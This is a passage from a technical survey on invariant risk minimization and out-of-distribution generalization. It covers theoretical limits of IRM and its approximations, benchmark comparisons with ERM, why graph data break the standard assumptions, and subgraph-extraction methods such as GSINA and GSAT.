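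An example with two environmental features shows how this happens. Both features have variance 1, and their means are (2y, y) in the first environment and (y, 2y) in the second. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both. The log-odds of the label given the sum are therefore three times the sum in both environments, so the IRM condition holds. A classifier that uses only the sum is 98% accurate. If the single invariant feature has mean y and variance 1, a classifier that uses only that feature is 84% accurate. A classifier that combines the invariant feature with the sum is 99% accurate, and it is again optimal in both environments. In a new environment where the environmental features have means (−2y, −y), the combined classifier is 7% accurate.

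A third training environment in which the two features have means (2y, 2y) would rule out the sum, because the sum's mean there is 4y. No other combination of the two features has the same mean in all three environments, so only the invariant feature remains.

This threshold is slightly lower than the one in the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, and Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that fewer environments are not enough. They also point out that the earlier theorem does not connect the rank of Φ to the IRM objective, so it gives no guarantee for the solution that the objective selects. They show that V-REx and other alternatives fail in similar ways. They expect photographs to have far more environmental dimensions than there are environments.

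### Nonlinear representations

When f can be nonlinear, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that passes the test in training and fails outside it. They place a ball around each mean of the environmental features in the training data, large enough to contain almost all the examples from that environment. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls and behaves like ERM outside them. The fraction of training data outside the balls shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental dimensions, d_e. For d_e = 100 and one choice of radius, it is at most about four in a million. The IRM penalty is of the order of that fraction squared, so no realistic sample would reveal the problem.

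A new environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means falls almost entirely outside the balls, where the predictor is the same as ERM. If the environmental features are also sufficiently reversed, its error rate can exceed 97%. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists. They don't show that gradient descent would find it, but a tiny penalty can't rule it out.

*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) contains a positive result for nonlinear models. Toyota and Fukumizu assume that one block of the input, X₁, has the same relation to the label in every environment, and that everything else can vary freely. For squared error, they prove that the solution of the two-level IRM problem minimises the worst-case risk under four conditions:

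- every representation that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all environments;
- the training data cover every possible value of X₁;
- the feature space has more dimensions than X₁;
- the distribution of the label given X₁ has a continuous density.

The last two assumptions are mild. The first is what Arjovsky and colleagues had to prove in the linear case, and Toyota and Fukumizu leave open which training environments would ensure it in their setting. Their theorem also concerns an exact solution of the two-level problem, which IRMv1 only approximates.

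### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the approximation can fail on a simplified version of Colored MNIST with two binary features, shape and colour. The label is +1 or −1. The shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and the colour disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other.

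By symmetry, it is enough to consider predictors with two numbers. Let the output be u times the shape when shape and colour agree, and v times the shape when they disagree. With squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment if

(0.9 − 0.8β)u² + (0.1 + 0.8β)v² = (0.9 − β)u + (β − 0.1)v.

Both sides of the equation are linear in β, so a pair (u, v) that satisfies it at two values of β satisfies it at all of them. Adding more environments of this kind to the first two therefore cannot rule out any more solutions. Of the four solutions, two are properly invariant: always predicting zero, and u = v = 0.8, which ignores the colour. The other two, (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956), depend on the colour.

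Among the four, (0.956, 0.294) has the lowest training error, so it is the one IRMv1 approaches as its penalty weight grows. Kamath and colleagues give these losses (half the mean squared error):

| Predictor | β = 0.2 (training) | β = 0.25 (training) | β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, two-level problem | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, unlimited penalty weight | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
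| Always zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

IRMv1 relies on the colour more than ERM does. The two extra solutions exist only if the shape disagrees with the label less than about 15% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST the rate is 25%, so they don't exist there. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with the lower noise, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. The failure was milder than in the exact calculation, but IRMv1 no longer had an advantage over ERM.

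Their second example concerns the full IRM problem. Two features each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label given either feature is 0.3 times that feature's value. A predictor that uses either feature alone can therefore be invariant, however often that feature is zero, but no invariant predictor uses both. The first feature is zero a third of the time in every environment. The second is zero less often than that in the training environments, so it is more informative there and IRM selects it. In other environments, the second feature is almost always zero. The loss of IRM's predictor then rises from as little as 0.455 to nearly 0.5, the loss of always predicting zero, while a predictor based on the first feature stays at 0.47.

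Sampling error also means that no predictor is exactly invariant on a finite dataset. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the exact scalar version of IRM finds the right rule and shifted the frequencies by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might. The only remaining solution was to always predict zero. IRMv1 with a moderate penalty weight tolerates such errors, but the weight has to suit the sample size.

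### When new data leave the training range

The linear theorem holds whatever values the features take in a new environment. Ahuja and colleagues (2021) prove that no such guarantee is possible for classification. The support of a feature is the set of values it can take, and support overlap means that a new environment contains no values outside those seen in training.

Suppose there are two invariant features. In training, all examples with label 1 lie near (1, 1) and all examples with label 0 lie near (−1, −1). The boundary could be the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 or the line x₁ = 0, since both separate the classes perfectly. The two lines give different labels to a new example at (−1, 2), and the training data don't determine which label is correct. Ahuja and colleagues show that every deterministic algorithm fails in some environment whenever the invariant features are bounded and the true boundary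 leaves a gap between the classes. Regression avoids this problem because the numerical labels determine the slope of a linear function, and therefore its values far from the training data.

Even when the invariant features stay within their training range, the spurious ones still matter. With fully informative features, ERM and IRM both succeed if every combination of feature values in the test data also appeared in training, even with some weight on the spurious feature. They fail when the spurious feature takes new values, as in the coin example where it jumped to 2. The information bottleneck fixes this failure. The proof assumes that the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent noise. Any weight on the spurious features then adds noise to the output and raises its entropy, so the predictor with the lowest entropy gives them no weight.

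The table shows which objectives have a guarantee in linear models. IB-ERM is the bottleneck without the invariance condition.

| Task | Invariant features | New values in the test environment | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Either type | Invariant features | no | no | no | no |
| Classification | Fully informative | Spurious features only | no | no | yes | yes |
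| Classification | Partially informative | Spurious features only | no | no | no | yes |
| Classification | Fully informative | None | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Classification | Partially informative | None | no | yes | no | yes |
| Regression | Fully informative | Any | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Regression | Partially informative | Any | no | yes | no | yes |

In theory, IB-IRM is the safest choice, since users rarely know which type of data they have. In practice, training doesn't always achieve the guaranteed result. On a synthetic classification test with fully informative features and three environments, ERM and IRM got 42% and 45% of the test examples wrong, while both bottleneck methods got almost none wrong. With six environments, IB-ERM's error was still only 2%, but IB-IRM's rose to 43%. Ahuja and colleagues suggest better tuning for cases where IB-IRM does worse than IB-ERM.

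### The comparison with ERM

While this theory was developing, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether any of the methods helped in practice. Earlier papers had used different datasets, network architectures and ways of choosing settings, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test suite with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three criteria for choosing a model. Carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best methods across all the datasets. They also argued that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

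Five years later, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) still wrote in *ODP-Bench* that no algorithm had shown a significant improvement over ERM, but they cited earlier benchmarks, including DomainBed, and did not repeat the comparison. They studied how to predict an existing model's performance on new data, which they propose as an alternative to training more robust models.

IRM does better on datasets with a known shortcut. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, compared it with ERM on Colored MNIST, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. They also tested GroupDRO, which minimises the error on the worst-performing group and so needs to know the groups. These are their accuracies on the worst group, in per cent:

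| Dataset | Environment diversity | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | low | 54 | 61 | not reported |
| Colored MNIST | high | 76 | 84 | not reported |
| CelebA | low | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| CelebA | high | 89 | 90 | 91 |
| Waterbirds | low | 68 | 74 | 79 |
| Waterbirds | high | 84 | 86 | 87 |

IRM beats ERM in every row and loses to GroupDRO wherever both appear. The effect of diversity is harder to interpret. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the "high diversity" setting also removes the shared bias that leads models to use the shortcut, so ERM improves by 13 and 16 points and IRM's lead shrinks. On Colored MNIST, "low diversity" means colour is equally reliable in all training environments. IRM should then do no better than ERM, so its seven-point lead must have another cause.

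These results and the text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that IRM helps when researchers know the shortcut and have environments in which its strength differs. The evidence from DomainBed makes it doubtful that IRM helps with environments that nobody designed.

### How different the environments must be

Zhou and colleagues offer an explanation for this pattern, using Gaussian data with d dimensions, of which k are invariant. They measure how much the environments differ with a number γ, which is roughly the largest gap between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, given the invariant features. If the label shifts the spurious features by the same amount in every environment, γ is zero and no amount of data can identify the invariant features.

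For data where the size of this shift varies, and varies in every spurious direction, they derive a critical number of examples per environment,

n* ∝ k(d − k) / (|E|·γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments. Well below n*, every method has a substantial error on some problem of this kind. Well above it, the squared error of the best method falls in proportion to 1/n. Halving γ quadruples the data needed, while halving the number of environments only doubles it, so a few very different environments can be worth more than many similar ones. Covering every spurious direction takes at least d − k + 1 environments, which matches the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

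In simulations with 20 features, 4 of them invariant, the share of correctly identified features rose from 20% to 100% when γ increased from 0.1 to 0.6, and from 70% to 100% when the sample size increased from 200 to 2,000. For real data, Zhou and colleagues suggest training an ERM model and measuring how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. If the typical variation is small, they recommend collecting data from more diverse environments before collecting more from similar ones.

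Even with enough diverse data, the problem may take too much computation to solve. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single invariant direction, and as few as two environments, that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate number of examples. Any fast algorithm that solved these problems would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that Zhou and colleagues assume to be hard. The assumption is unproved, and the result concerns worst cases. In their synthetic tests, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. Gu and colleagues' NP-hardness result for subsets of variables supports the same conclusion.

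### What a stronger penalty does to a shortcut

Even with good environments, the user has to choose the strength of the penalty. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, use tools from Landau's theory of phase transitions to study what happens to a shortcut as the penalty gets stronger. In physics, that theory describes how a magnet loses its magnetisation as the temperature rises. Here the magnetisation corresponds to the weight the model gives to a feature, and the temperature to the strength of the penalty.

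Their basic model has one feature, whose coefficient b is the product of two trained parameters, as in a very small two-layer network. Near b = 0, a penalty can act in two ways. It can contribute a term quadratic in the parameters, with strength λ₂, or a quartic term, with strength λ₄. At the end of training the coefficient has size

|b| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂s))) / (m + λ₄s),

where a is the feature's association with the label, s its sensitivity to the environment, μ the strength of ordinary weight decay and m the curvature of the loss.

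Take a = m = s = 1 and μ = 0.1. Without a penalty, b is 0.9. A quadratic penalty reduces b to exactly zero at λ₂ = 9.9. A quartic penalty shrinks b to 0.09 at λ₄ = 9 and 0.009 at λ₄ = 99, but never to zero.

Wang and colleagues classify the leading terms of IRM and V-REx as quartic. This is consistent with the three-variable regression, where IRMv1 left some weight on the effect at every finite penalty. IRM also has higher-order terms that can make the weight fall abruptly, or even rise, when the penalty is very strong. Penalties that match the average features across environments are quadratic, so they can remove a shortcut completely, but they can also remove a stable feature if its distribution shifts. A good penalty strength exists only if the shortcut disappears at a lower strength than the stable feature does. This depends on how predictive each feature is relative to its sensitivity.

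The formula is exact only for this small model with squared error. In networks with ReLU activations, Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast between elimination and gradual shrinkage, but at different penalty strengths, so users can't yet choose the strength from the theory. In the small model, the penalties damaged the stable features sooner with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, probably because even a stable feature appears to vary in a small sample.

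## Why the assumptions made for tables and images fail on graphs

The guarantees for IRM and related methods require inputs to be vectors whose coordinates mean the same thing in every example. They also require recorded environments and independent examples. Graph data can break each of these assumptions.

### No fixed coordinates

A graph is often written as an adjacency matrix, which has a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j share an edge, and a 0 otherwise. If ethanol's atoms are numbered carbon, carbon, oxygen, the entry in row 1 and column 2 is 1. If the oxygen becomes node 2 and the middle carbon node 3, the same entry is 0, although the molecule is the same. A molecule with more atoms also has a larger matrix. A linear model therefore has no "feature 7" that it could weight in one molecule and find again in the next. Averages such as E[XXᵀ], which the linear theorem of Arjovsky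 and colleagues relies on, have no clear meaning for raw graphs.

A GNN adds or averages its node vectors so that the result doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered and every graph gets a vector of the same length. But the size of the graph still affects what the coordinates mean. After one step of message passing, the node vectors of ethanol add up to (5, 2). Propanol has one more carbon and the same hydroxyl group (the oxygen with its hydrogen) at the end of the chain, and its vectors add up to (8, 2). The carbon coordinate grows with the chain, while the oxygen coordinate stays at 2. The averages are (1.67, 0.67) for ethanol and (2, 0.5) for propanol, so averaging makes the oxygen coordinate shrink as the chain gets longer. If the hydroxyl group determines the label, a classifier trained on averages from short chains may misjudge long ones.

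In a real GNN, the map from graph to vector is also nonlinear, so the linear theorems for IRM do not cover it.

### Shifts in features, structure and size

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shifts in node features, such as the words in a paper, from shifts in topology, such as the size of a graph, and the two can occur separately or together. *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds that each shift can have its own type of spurious correlation. For example, the structure may depend on the causes of the label (FIIF) while the node features depend on the label itself (PIIF). In the paper's experiments, GNNs lost more accuracy when the two types were mixed this way.

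Distribution shifts also differ in which part of the joint distribution P(G, Y) = P(Y | G)·P(G) changes, where G is a graph and Y is its label. A covariate shift changes P(G) but not P(Y | G), while a concept shift changes P(Y | G).

*GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark with both covariate and concept shifts. In its GOOD-Motif dataset, each graph consists of a base and a small attached pattern, the motif, which alone determines the label. For the covariate shift, the training graphs have wheel, tree or ladder bases and the test graphs have path bases (*Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift*, 2024). For the concept shift, each base usually appears with one particular motif in training, and this pairing changes in the test data.

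The second example doesn't quite fit the definition. The motif is part of the graph and fixes the label, so P(Y | G) cannot change for the graph as a whole. The relation between the label and the base changes instead. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that their concept shifts also change P(G). According to *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023), the GOOD shifts can be implemented properly only on synthetic graphs or by adding synthetic features. The meanings of the terms also vary between papers. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) uses "covariate shift" only for changes in node or edge features that leave the topology unchanged.

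GNNs can predict much less well when the test molecules differ from the training ones. Gui and colleagues trained GNNs with ERM to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV replication, and scored them by the area under the ROC curve, where random guessing gets 50. The score fell from 82.8 on familiar scaffolds (the core structures of molecules) to 69.6 on new ones. When they split the molecules by size instead, it fell from 83.7 to 59.9.

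### Missing environment labels

Chen and colleagues argue that environment labels for graphs are hard to obtain because assigning them takes expert knowledge. Most people can recognise a beach in a photograph, but it may take a chemist to tell which molecules arose under similar conditions.

This argument is weaker for groupings that a program can compute, such as a molecule's atom count or scaffold, both of which GOOD uses as environments. It is harder to know whether a grouping leaves the relation between the causes and the label unchanged.

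Researchers without environment labels sometimes split the training data at random, but this creates no systematic differences between the groups for IRM to use. Chen and colleagues compare such a split to dividing the data into mini-batches, which ordinary training already does.

### Nodes are not independent examples

When labels belong to nodes, Chen and colleagues suggest treating each node's ego-graph as a separate graph and looking for the invariant part inside it. But in a citation network, the ego-graphs of connected papers overlap, so ten thousand papers from one network may carry less information than ten thousand separate graphs.

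The environments overlap too. In one of the GOOD datasets, a citation network, the environment is the publication year. A paper from 2018 may cite one from 2010, and the 2018 paper's ego-graph then contains a node from another environment.

*Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues that classical learning theory does not suit the statistical nature of graph data. Some newer work instead assumes a specific random-graph model, such as the contextual stochastic block model, in which a node's group influences both its features and its edges. This yields precise error rates, but only for graphs that follow the model. A proof also shows that IRM can fail on node-level tasks.

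### A causal model of graph generation

To say what "invariant" means for a graph, Chen and colleagues describe how the graph comes about. They start with two hidden variables: C, which the environment E does not affect, and S, which it does. Each produces one part of the graph, and a third step joins the parts:

G_c ← f₁(C)
G_s ← f₂(S)
G ← f₃(G_c, G_s)

G_c is the invariant subgraph and G_s the spurious subgraph. A learner sees only the assembled graph G and its label, not which parts of G belong to which subgraph. Joining the two subgraphs can be as simple as adding an edge between them, or much more complicated. Both hidden variables can influence the graph's structure as well as its node features.

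The label depends on C, and there are two basic ways for S to become correlated with it:

Y ← f(C)
FIIF: S ← h(C, E)
PIIF: S ← h(Y, E)

Suppose a functional group, a small cluster of atoms such as the hydroxyl group, determines whether a molecule is active in a test. The functional group is G_c and the scaffold it attaches to is G_s. If a laboratory's synthesis method attaches this group more easily to one scaffold than to others, the scaffold depends on the group, which is the fully informative case. Now suppose the laboratory first tests small fragments and then attaches those that tested active to its preferred scaffold. The scaffold then depends on the test result, including any measurement errors, so the invariant features are only partially informative. In both cases, a laboratory with different practices is a new environment.

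Chen and colleagues leave measurement errors out of their equations for simplicity, but the second case depends on them. If Y were an exact function of C, S could add nothing once C was known, so the second case would also be fully informative. In their experiments with partially informative features, they flip 5% of the labels and tie the node features to the flipped labels. A graph can also contain both kinds of spurious part at once.

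Under either mechanism, P(Y | G_c) is the same in every environment. Chen and colleagues conclude that a GNN should find G_c and predict Y from it alone. Their method, CIGA, searches for the subgraph that graphs of the same class share.

### Labels without a subgraph of their own

This strategy requires the cause of the label to lie in a particular part of the graph, as it does for some chemical properties. Zhang and colleagues asked domain experts to mark the atoms that indicate a property in two molecular datasets, and also generated synthetic graphs in which the relevant nodes were known. They report that GNNs generalised better to shifted data when training steered them towards such nodes.

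Other labels depend on the whole graph. Ethanol mixes with water in any proportion, but octanol, which has the same hydroxyl group on a chain of eight carbons, hardly dissolves. The label therefore depends on the length of the chain as well as the hydroxyl group. One of the GOOD datasets has a measure of solubility as its label and molecule size as an environment. The benchmark's design calls for environments that are irrelevant to the label, but it is doubtful that size is irrelevant to solubility.

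An even clearer case is a random graph whose label is the probability that two nodes share an edge. Every pair of nodes gives a little evidence about this probability, and no part of the graph contains it. Chen and colleagues fit such graphs into their model by letting G_c contain all the edges and G_s the node features. A method that keeps only some of the edges would lose part of the evidence.

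### The SPMotif test

In *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) created Spurious-Motif (SPMotif), a synthetic dataset in which the invariant subgraph is known. Each graph joins a motif (a cycle, house or crane), which is its label, to a base (a tree, ladder or wheel). In the training data, each motif appears with its own designated base with probability b, and with each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2. At b = 0.33, the base carries no information about the label. At b = 0.90, a classifier that used only the base would be right 90% of the time in training, but only a third of the time on the test data, where motifs and bases are paired at random.

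Chen and colleagues trained GNNs on 9,000 such graphs. In the "structure" version the node features are random. In the "mixed" version, the node features also match the label with probability b. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

| Objective | Structure, b = 0.33 | Structure, b = 0.60 | Structure, b = 0.90 | Mixed, b = 0.33 | Mixed, b = 0.60 | Mixed, b = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
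| ERM | 59.5 | 55.5 | 49.6 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 41.4 |
| IRM | 57.2 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 40.7 |
| V-REx | 54.6 | 53.6 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 48.3 | 43.3 |
| IB-IRM | 58.3 | 54.4 | 45.1 | 57.7 | 50.8 | 40.3 |

ERM reached 88.7% when the data were shuffled so that training and test graphs came from the same distribution. All four objectives score far below that, and all do worse at b = 0.90 than at b = 0.33. IRM's rise to 61.7% at b = 0.60 is probably chance, since the standard deviations across runs in this table range from about 1 to 10 points.

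The spurious correlation explains only part of the shortfall. At b = 0.33 there is no such correlation, yet ERM's accuracy is already 29 points lower than on shuffled data, probably because the test data also include graphs with larger bases. Raising b to 0.90 lowers accuracy by another 10 points. Gui and colleagues separated the two effects in GOOD-Motif, where ERM's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 81.4% when the pairing of bases and motifs changed, and from 92.3% to 51.7% when the graphs changed in size.

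The table is also a weak test of IRM. Chen and colleagues had no environment labels for these graphs and gave IRM, V-REx and IB-IRM random partitions instead. The motif is also fully informative in the structure version, and the theory of Ahuja and colleagues gives IRM no advantage over ERM in that case. With the actual environment labels in GOOD-Motif, IRM scored 80.7% against ERM's 81.4% under the changed pairing, and 70.7% against 68.7% on new bases. But Gui and colleagues deliberately made the pairings similar across the training environments so that the shortcut would not average out, which left IRM little variation to use. None of these results shows how IRM would do on graphs if the shortcut's strength varied widely between environments, as it did in the text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues.

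Accuracy on SPMotif also depends on the training setup. In the original experiments, Wu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 43.0% for ERM without a correlation and 33.6% at b = 0.90, which is about the level of guessing. Chen and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to model selection, because the original code kept the model from the last training epoch instead of the one with the best validation score.

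More powerful networks did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried deeper GNNs and a type that can distinguish more graphs than standard GNNs. Both sometimes did better than standard GNNs when the correlation was weak, but they did about the same when it was strong.

### Changes in graph size

*Size-Invariant Graph Representations for Graph Classification Extrapolations* (Bevilacqua, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2021) gives a guarantee for changes in size, but only for graphs generated from a graphon, a function W(u, v) with values between 0 and 1. Each node has a random position between 0 and 1, and nodes at positions u and v share an edge with probability W(u, v). The label depends on W, and the environment sets the number of nodes.

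In the simplest case, W is a constant p. Bevilacqua and colleagues trained GNNs to predict whether p was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 in graphs with 80 nodes, and tested them on graphs with 140. In the training graphs, a node has on average 15.8, 39.5 or 63.2 neighbours, depending on p. In a graph with 140 nodes and p = 0.5, the average is 69.5. A network that had learned to infer p from the number of neighbours would therefore predict 0.8. GIN, a GNN that adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours, classified every new graph of the training size correctly but only 64% of the larger ones.

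Their solution is to describe each graph by the densities of small patterns. The density of a pattern with k nodes is the share of all sets of k nodes that form it. If each pair of nodes is linked with probability p = 0.5, a graph with 80 nodes contains about 10,300 triangles and one with 140 nodes about 55,900, but in both graphs about one in eight sets of three nodes forms a triangle. Classifiers based on densities classified every test graph correctly.

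The theorem behind this concerns a training graph with N₁ nodes and a test graph with N₂ nodes from the same graphon. The probability that any density differs between them by more than ε is at most

2M·[exp(−ε²N₁/8k²) + exp(−ε²N₂/8k²)],

where M is the number of connected patterns with up to k nodes. Larger patterns reveal more about W but need larger graphs. Without node features, there are four patterns for k = 3. For ε = 0.1, the bound then falls below 5% only when both graphs have about 41,500 nodes, and for k = 4 they need about 85,600. At 80 nodes the bound is above 1 and so guarantees nothing, although the method worked.

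IRM barely helped with this task. Bevilacqua and colleagues trained GIN on graphs of two sizes, treating each size as an environment, and adding the IRM penalty raised accuracy from 65% to 66%. When all training graphs have the same size, there is only one environment and IRM does not apply.

Molecules don't belong to the graphon family. In a graphon model, the average number of neighbours grows in proportion to the size of the graph, whereas a carbon atom has at most four bonds in any molecule. In a chain of n atoms, the share of pairs with a bond is 2/n, which shrinks towards zero as the chain grows. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (2026) lists later theoretical work on "graphops", which extends the analysis to sparse graphs, and work that traces failures to changes in nodes' neighbourhoods.

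Real data can also violate the assumption that the environment sets the size independently of the label. In NCI1, a standard set of molecules, Chen and colleagues report that one class makes up 62% of the smallest half of the molecules but only 19% of the largest tenth. Training a model on the small molecules and testing it on the large ones therefore changes the class balance as well as the size.

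*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem more generally, starting with a choice of which small and large inputs count as equivalent. Copying every entry turns the vector (1, 2) into (1, 1, 2, 2), which has the same average, while padding with zeros turns it into (1, 2, 0, 0), which has the same sum. A model transfers across sizes if it gives equivalent inputs the same output and similar inputs similar outputs. The right equivalence depends on the data and the task. Pattern densities stay the same when every node is copied, so they suit the edge-probability task. They don't suit a label that depends on the presence of a single hydroxyl group, because each carbon added to the chain lowers the group's density without removing the group.

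## Extracting a subgraph inside a neural network

Most methods that label whole graphs split the network into an extractor and a classifier to predict from the invariant subgraph alone. The extractor scores the edges or nodes and uses the scores to select a subgraph. The classifier then predicts the label from that subgraph. Both are usually GNNs, and they train together.

### One molecule through the network

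Propanol has a chain of three carbons and an oxygen, and the label here is whether a molecule has a hydroxyl group. One step of message passing, as in the ethanol example, gives the four atoms the vectors (2, 0), (3, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1). The second number in each vector is an oxygen count.

The extractor scores each bond from the vectors of its two atoms. Real extractors use a small neural network for this, but in this example the score s is twice the sum of the two atoms' oxygen counts, minus 2. The three bonds score −2, 0 and 2, with the carbon–oxygen bond highest. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns these scores into weights of 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88.

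These weights can serve as a soft mask. The classifier starts again from the original atom features and multiplies each message by the weight of its bond. After one step, its node vectors add up to (5.12, 1.88), compared with (8, 2) without a mask. Each extra carbon in the chain adds 1.24 to the first number instead of 3, so chain length still affects the classifier's input, but less.

A hard top-k cut keeps the k highest-scoring bonds and deletes the rest, along with any atoms left without bonds. With k = 1, only the carbon–oxygen bond remains, and the vectors add up to (2, 2) however long the chain is.

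### Getting gradients through the selection

The hard cut is difficult to train. Raising the top score from 2 to 2.1 leaves the same bond selected, so the loss doesn't change and its gradient is zero. Gradient descent then can't improve the extractor.

Two early methods, DIR and CIGA, multiply the kept edges by their scores, which gives those scores a gradient. *Improving Subgraph Extraction for Graph Invariant Learning via Graph Sinkhorn Attention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) calls this only partially differentiable, because the discarded part of the graph drops out of the computation. If the extractor wrongly discards the carbon–oxygen bond, training cannot directly raise that bond's score.

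Random sampling gives low-scoring edges a chance to take part. The extractor could keep each edge with probability sigmoid(s), but a coin flip is as discrete as a top-k cut. The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces the flip with a smooth function of the score s and a random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

α = sigmoid((s + log u − log(1 − u))/τ).

The middle bond has s = 0. If u = 0.7, its weight α is 0.70 at temperature τ = 1 and 0.9998 at τ = 0.1. At any temperature, α exceeds one half with probability sigmoid(s), the same as the chance of heads in the corresponding coin flip. Since all the randomness is in u, α has an ordinary derivative with respect to s.

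Graph Sinkhorn Attention (GSINA), the method of Yan and colleagues, makes the top-k cut itself smooth. It treats selection as a transport problem with two destinations, "invariant" and "spurious". Of N edges, a total weight of rN must go to the first destination and the rest to the second, and sending a high-scoring edge to the second is expensive. An entropy term with weight τ lets an edge divide its weight between the two. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this with a table of two rows and one column per edge, alternately rescaling the rows to their required totals and the columns to 1. These steps are only multiplications and divisions, so gradients pass through them. With two destinations the solution has a simple form,

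αₑ = sigmoid((2sₑ − c)/τ),

where the constant c makes the weights add up to rN. Edges therefore compete, because a higher weight for one means lower weights for others. For propanol with r = 1/3, the different kinds of selection give these weights:

| Selection | Far carbon–carbon bond | Middle carbon–carbon bond | Carbon–oxygen bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid mask | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Hard cut, k = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
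| Sinkhorn, τ = 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn, τ = 1 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Sinkhorn, τ = 5 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Yan and colleagues use τ = 1 and add Gumbel noise to the scores during training. GSINA also multiplies each node's final vector by the largest weight among its edges. In the sigmoid example, this would cut the effect of each further carbon from 1.24 to 0.15. Both additions improved accuracy on SPMotif, the synthetic dataset of motifs and bases, at least with PNA, a GNN that combines neighbours' vectors in several ways at once. Removing the noise lowered accuracy at b = 0.5 from 76.4% to 70.0%, and removing the node weights lowered accuracy at b = 0.7 from 74.0% to 58.7%.

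### The size budget

The share r limits the size of the extracted subgraph. At r = 1, every edge has weight 1 and GSINA is the same as ERM. If r is too large, the subgraph includes spurious edges, and if it is too small, the classifier loses part of the invariant subgraph. On six datasets, Yan and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise and then fall as r increased.

The best value of r depends on the network, so it doesn't measure the invariant subgraph. On SPMotif with b = 0.5, Yan and colleagues used validation data to choose r = 0.6 for GIN but 0.1 for PNA, although the motifs are the same. A fixed share of edges also fits poorly when graphs change in size. Their training graphs have 35 edges on average and their test graphs 131, mostly because the bases are larger. A share that just covers the motif in training would therefore keep almost four times as many edges at test time.

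Other methods add a penalty on the total edge weight instead of fixing it. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, varied the strength of such a penalty on graphs that contain either a house or a cycle. Accuracy was 95% to 97% with weak penalties and 81% with the strongest. But Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that weak constraints leave redundant edges in the selection, and that models trained from different random seeds then select different subgraphs.

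### GSAT: noise instead of a budget

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, propose Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), which limits how much information the selected subgraph carries instead of setting a size budget. They point out that the groups that make a molecule insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a cluster of ten carbons, and that these groups may be scattered over the molecule.

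GSAT's extractor gives each edge a probability p, and in every training pass the edge stays in the graph with that probability, by the Gumbel-softmax trick. A single GNN with two different final layers serves as both extractor and classifier. The objective is an information bottleneck, like the one in IB-IRM:

maximise I(G_S; Y) − β·I(G_S; G).

G_S is the sampled subgraph, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises information about the input graph.

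Neither term is practical to compute, so Miao and colleagues optimise bounds on them. The first becomes the usual classification loss. The second becomes a penalty on each edge,

p·log(p/r) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

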